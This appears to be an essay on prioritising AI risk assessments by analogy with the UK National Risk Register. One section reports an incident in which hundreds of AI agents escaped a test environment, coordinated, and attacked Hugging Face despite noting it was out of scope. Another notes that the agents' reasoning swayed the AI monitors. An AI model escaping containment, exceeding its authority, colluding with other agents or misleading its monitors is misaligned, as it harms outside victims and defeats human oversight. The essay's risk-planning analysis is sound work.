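The Cabinet Office's July 2026 press release, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*, describes the register as a planning tool that helps professionals prepare for risks. A pandemic belongs near the top of the register even if officials would learn nothing from studying pandemics further, because hospitals still need to be ready for one.

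An AI assessor with a few weeks before a model's release must instead decide where an investigation would do the most good. That depends on the expected harm, but also on the chance that someone will act on the findings and on how much harm the action would prevent. Here are two domains with invented figures.

| Domain | Expected harm | Chance that assessment prompts action | Harm prevented by the action | Value of assessment |
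|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1% | Half, or 500 | 1% × 500 = 5 |
| B | 200 | 20% | Half, or 100 | 20% × 100 = 20 |

A has five times the expected harm, but assessing B is worth four times as much. Assessing A would be worth as much as assessing B only if its chance of prompting action rose to 4%. But if B took eight weeks to assess and A took one, assessing B would be worth 2.5 a week and assessing A would be worth 5, so a team short of time should start with A.

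The 1% for A could have several causes. The developer may already treat the domain as dangerous and have strong safeguards, so another test would change little. There may be no test good enough to convince anyone, or the results may go to people with no power to delay a release. If the cause is a lack of good tests, the low value is a reason to develop them. A test that raised A's chance from 1% to 10% would make each later assessment of A worth 50, more than an assessment of B. A team that looked only at the value of its next assessment would keep putting off the domain with the greatest expected harm.

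An assessment can also do damage. Suppose a weak test of A has a 2% chance of wrongly reassuring the developer, who then drops a safeguard and doubles the expected harm. The test then adds 2% × 1,000 = 20 to the expected harm, which is four times its benefit.

Nobody can estimate these quantities precisely for every domain, but a quick look at each domain would often be enough to distinguish a 1% chance of action from a 20% chance. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022) suggests that organisations use a short set of questions to identify potentially high-risk AI systems, and reserve in-depth assessment for those. Assessors could screen the domains within a single system in the same way.

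### Scenarios, owners and dates

The part of the national method most worth copying is the written scenario on a standard template, which would let biologists and security engineers question each other's scores as British departments do. An AI template could ask for:

- who or what causes the harm, and what the model contributes
- the number of people harmed, and how long the harm lasts
- the likelihood, with the period it covers and the date of the estimate
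- the harm and likelihood without safeguards, and again with them
- how each test result would change the likelihood or the harm
- how confident the assessors are, and why

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), from the AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford, found that companies' safety frameworks often don't explain how they get from evaluation results to the severity and likelihood of harm. A manager can't compare cybersecurity risk with biological risk using a result like "The model solved 80% of the exercises." An estimate such as "The model would raise the number of groups able to carry out this attack from about 20 to about 60" makes the comparison possible, and an outside expert can challenge it.

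The British template's top impact score starts at just over 1,000 deaths, which is too low for a field where people worry about millions of deaths. Assessors should add three more bands, each ten times as wide as the last, to separate disasters that now get the same score.

Every scenario also needs an institution responsible for it. According to The Strategist's article, Australia has regulators for AI in medical devices and in aviation, but nobody is responsible for the risks of general-purpose AI. Mengesha and colleagues found a similar gap in the UK, where no body is assigned to work out which capabilities departments together need for an AI crisis. They recommend choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance. This would take few resources, and Germany's unused coronavirus scenario is a good example of what happens without a lead institution.

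Inside a company, a risk's owner should be a named person with the authority to ask for a delay. Developers should not let the owner score the risk, as Britain does, or let a product manager who wants to launch a model score its dangers.

A likelihood means little without a time window, but five years is probably too long for AI. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Task length grows 8-fold in two years at the slower rate, and about 28-fold if it doubles every five months. Harm may not grow at the same rate as task length, but an assessor looking five years ahead would mostly be guessing which trend would continue.

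A better standard window for every domain would be one year from a stated date, with an estimate over a longer period for dangers that take years to prepare for. Britain's use of different windows for attacks and accidents would be especially confusing for AI, since the same model could be involved in both.

Assessors should also redo their estimates when something important changes. The Royal Academy of Engineering recommends basing each risk's review timetable on how sensitive the risk is to changes in technology and society. AIGI (2025) proposes reassessing AI systems at defined points, from before the main stage of training to after release.

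### Preparing for common consequences

Like a government, an AI developer can prepare for effects that several domains share. A developer that can quickly stop every copy of a model, cancel the passwords the model has used and warn the affected organisations is better prepared for a criminal's attack, an agent that exceeds its authority or a stolen account.

The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues gives some support to this approach for governments. The two most widely useful capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, stayed near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried. All but one of the 13 capabilities would generally need to be prepared in advance. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, with no substitute for any of them, so a government with half of the capabilities might be barely better off than one with none. Because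 there were so few ratings, these results are better treated as hypotheses to test than as a list of capabilities to acquire.

Knowing which consequences several risks share helps people decide what to prepare, but not which domain to investigate first. Some preparations work only for certain models. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

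### Several scenarios for each domain

AI assessors should not use a single scenario to represent a whole domain. "Cyber attack", for example, covers a novice who uses a model to write ransomware, a state that uses one to find unknown flaws, and a model that attacks somebody without being asked. Each needs different tests and safeguards. The British register already divides cyber attacks to some extent, with separate scenarios for water infrastructure and police systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

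Mengesha and colleagues found that the number of indispensable capabilities varied about as much between scenarios in the same class as between classes. If a fuller study confirms this, an assessor who picks one cyber scenario and one biological scenario may learn more about those two scenarios than about the two domains.

To choose scenarios for cyber attacks, for example, the team asks three questions with two possible answers each: whether anyone intends the outcome, whether access to the capability is concentrated or widespread, and whether a human approves the decisive action. The answers give eight combinations, and the team looks for a scenario to fit each one. Assessors short of time could write only the scenarios that need different tests. But going through all eight combinations makes them less likely to overlook unfamiliar scenarios, as British planners overlooked other pandemics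 when they focused on influenza.

The United States had a similar problem with its National Planning Scenarios, which it used to decide what emergency services should be able to do. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. In AI, the familiar threat is a person with bad intentions, because police and security services already know how to think about such people. A list of AI risks made up mostly of threats from criminals and terrorists would lead to tests of what a model will do for them, but few tests of what it might do by itself.

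Past events are a poor guide to threats like that. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advised the government to supplement data on past pandemics with an assessment of what is feasible. AI assessors need such assessments even more, since most of the events that worry them have never happened.

### Keeping the likelihood current

By February 2020, the likelihood of ministers' worst-case scenario for COVID-19 had changed much faster than its description. The same could happen with AI risks. According to ITPro, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted cyber attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Victims may have become better at recognising and reporting such attacks, but assessors would still have needed to review an October estimate of their likelihood by December.

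Each time assessors circulate a scenario, they should give its current likelihood and the previous one. A manager who reads "2% in March, 15% now" will notice a change they would miss if they read only "worst case". Assessors should also agree in advance which events will make them revise the estimate, such as a model passing a particular test or a competitor reporting a serious incident.

### The Hugging Face incident

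The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had first escaped from a closed test environment. Outside investigators found that 688 agents took part and organised themselves without human direction, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack, says report*. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their test, but nearly all of those that did still took part.

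The incident belongs to at least three domains, because it was a cyber attack, nobody had authorised it, and it involved coordination among agents. A cybersecurity team would test whether a model has the skill to break into such a system. A team that studies loss of control would test whether the model goes beyond its instructions. Either team might examine one agent at a time and miss what hundreds would do together.

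Suppose one agent has a 1% chance (an invented figure) of starting an unauthorised attack. If 700 such agents act independently, the chance that at least one starts an attack is 1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰, or about 99.9%. If most of the others then follow, an assessor who tested only one agent and judged the risk fairly low would have missed nearly all of the danger.

People also disagree about what to call the incident. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She argued that people were confusing autonomy with a faulty reward on a task the AI had been directed to do and given access for. She wrote this in July, before the investigators reported that many agents had recognised the attack as outside their test. That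 finding weakens her objection but doesn't refute it, because a system can describe a limit correctly and still pursue the score it was trained to maximise.

Assessors don't need to decide which domain a risk belongs to before they write the scenario. They can start with an event, such as "a large group of agents attacks an outside company during a test", and ask what would make it more likely and who would stop it. If they start with the domains instead, the cybersecurity and control teams may each see the attack as the other's problem.

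A short list of combined scenarios would help. UKHSA's assessment of health threats offers a precedent, with "combined events" as one of its seven themes. AI assessors have far fewer combinations to consider than the Cabinet Office. Even a list of 24 domains has only 276 pairs, which one person could screen in about seven weeks by spending an hour on each. The pairs most worth studying are those where one danger disables the defence against the other, as with a flood and a blackout.

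### Who challenges the assessment

AI developers need something like the independent panels that question British departments. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident shows how a company can limit outside scrutiny while cooperating. OpenAI let in researchers from two nonprofits, METR (which evaluates AI systems) and Redwood Research. But it dictated the terms, confined the investigation to one week of a two-month episode, and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months in less depth.

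The researchers also used AI models to help analyse the agents' actions. METR's chief scientist said the agents' reasoning often swayed those models and called the analysis "very credulous". Assessors who use AI to check AI should therefore have people review a sample of the checking model's conclusions, especially the reassuring ones.

METR wants independent researchers to lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants them to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Challengers should have similar access before an incident. They should also be able to propose scenarios the company has left out, because a panel that can only comment on the company's list will struggle to find what is missing.

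### Where the analogy weakens

National assessors can look up how often rivers flood, but AI assessors have few such base rates. In May 2026 METR published a report with 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. They are useful evidence that such behaviour happens, but they don't show how often. Forty-four incidents in 10,000 tasks would be alarming, while 44 in a billion might be less so. Some incidents also probably went unnoticed.

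Better reporting would help, but developers may have little obligation to provide it. In October 2026 British ministers said they were looking at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that the announcement set no timetable and placed no obligation on AI developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

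Expert opinion can only partly fill the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Alexander Saeri and colleagues, reports that experts assessed 24 risks and judged each more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. They may be right, but this threshold can't be used to rank the risks because all of them pass it.

The British register has the same difficulty with terrorism and cyber attacks, which are a closer comparison for AI than floods because they also involve opponents who adapt. If a developer blocks one kind of dangerous request, an attacker can rephrase it or use another model. Good Ancestors cites research in which open-weight models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests before researchers removed the safeguards, and about 95% after.

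AI developers can also change the hazard or keep it from the public, which governments can't do with a storm. OpenAI, for example, paused some work on its Astra model in August 2026. The likelihood of harm therefore depends partly on a decision that the assessment is supposed to inform. The chance of a severe attack within a year might be 4% if anyone can use a model, 1% if only vetted customers can, and 0.2% if it stays inside the company (invented figures). The assessment should give all three figures, because publishing only one as "the likelihood" would hide the effect of that decision.

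Because of this difference, AI assessments can help prevent a danger as well as help people cope with it, which makes them more useful than the analogy suggests. But developers profit from the hazard they assess, so they have a stronger reason to underestimate it than a government department has to underestimate floods.

### Severity or probability

Someone who accepts all this could conclude that AI assessors should rank domains by severity alone. There are few base rates, capabilities change within months, attackers adapt, and developers can change the hazard. Any probability is therefore partly a guess, and a wrong guess could push the worst danger to the bottom of the list. The Royal Academy of Engineering makes a milder version of this argument when it recommends ranking national risks by impact and preparedness.

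But the same problems make severity hard to estimate. Nobody has a record of how many people die when an advanced AI system escapes control, and the number would depend on the system's abilities. The Australian survey shows that a ranking by severity can also depend on where the assessor draws the line. Slightly more experts gave a high-impact rating to access to dangerous capabilities (77%) than to loss of control (74%). At the catastrophic level the order reversed, with 42% for access to dangerous capabilities and 54% for loss of control.

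Assessors who leave out probabilities still weight their scenarios implicitly. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that if nobody assigns weights, the mix of scenarios in the collection determines how much each domain counts. A collection with eight loss-of-control scenarios and four biological ones counts loss of control twice as heavily, even if the team didn't intend it.

Rough probabilities are often enough to rank two domains. If one domain's main scenario would kill 1 million people and another's would kill 10,000, the second has more expected harm only if its scenario is more than 100 times as likely.

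When experts can't agree even on a comparison like that, the case for ranking by severity is much stronger. If their estimates differ by a factor of 1,000 and the worst outcome is irreversible, it is reasonable to investigate the more severe domain first, just as a family that could never rebuild its house may deal with fire before burst pipes. Assessors could also reserve a fixed part of their time, perhaps a fifth, for the most severe domains, however unlikely they seem. They should spend some of that time developing better tests, since otherwise they would keep passing over domains with great expected harm but no convincing test in favor of ones that are easier to assess.
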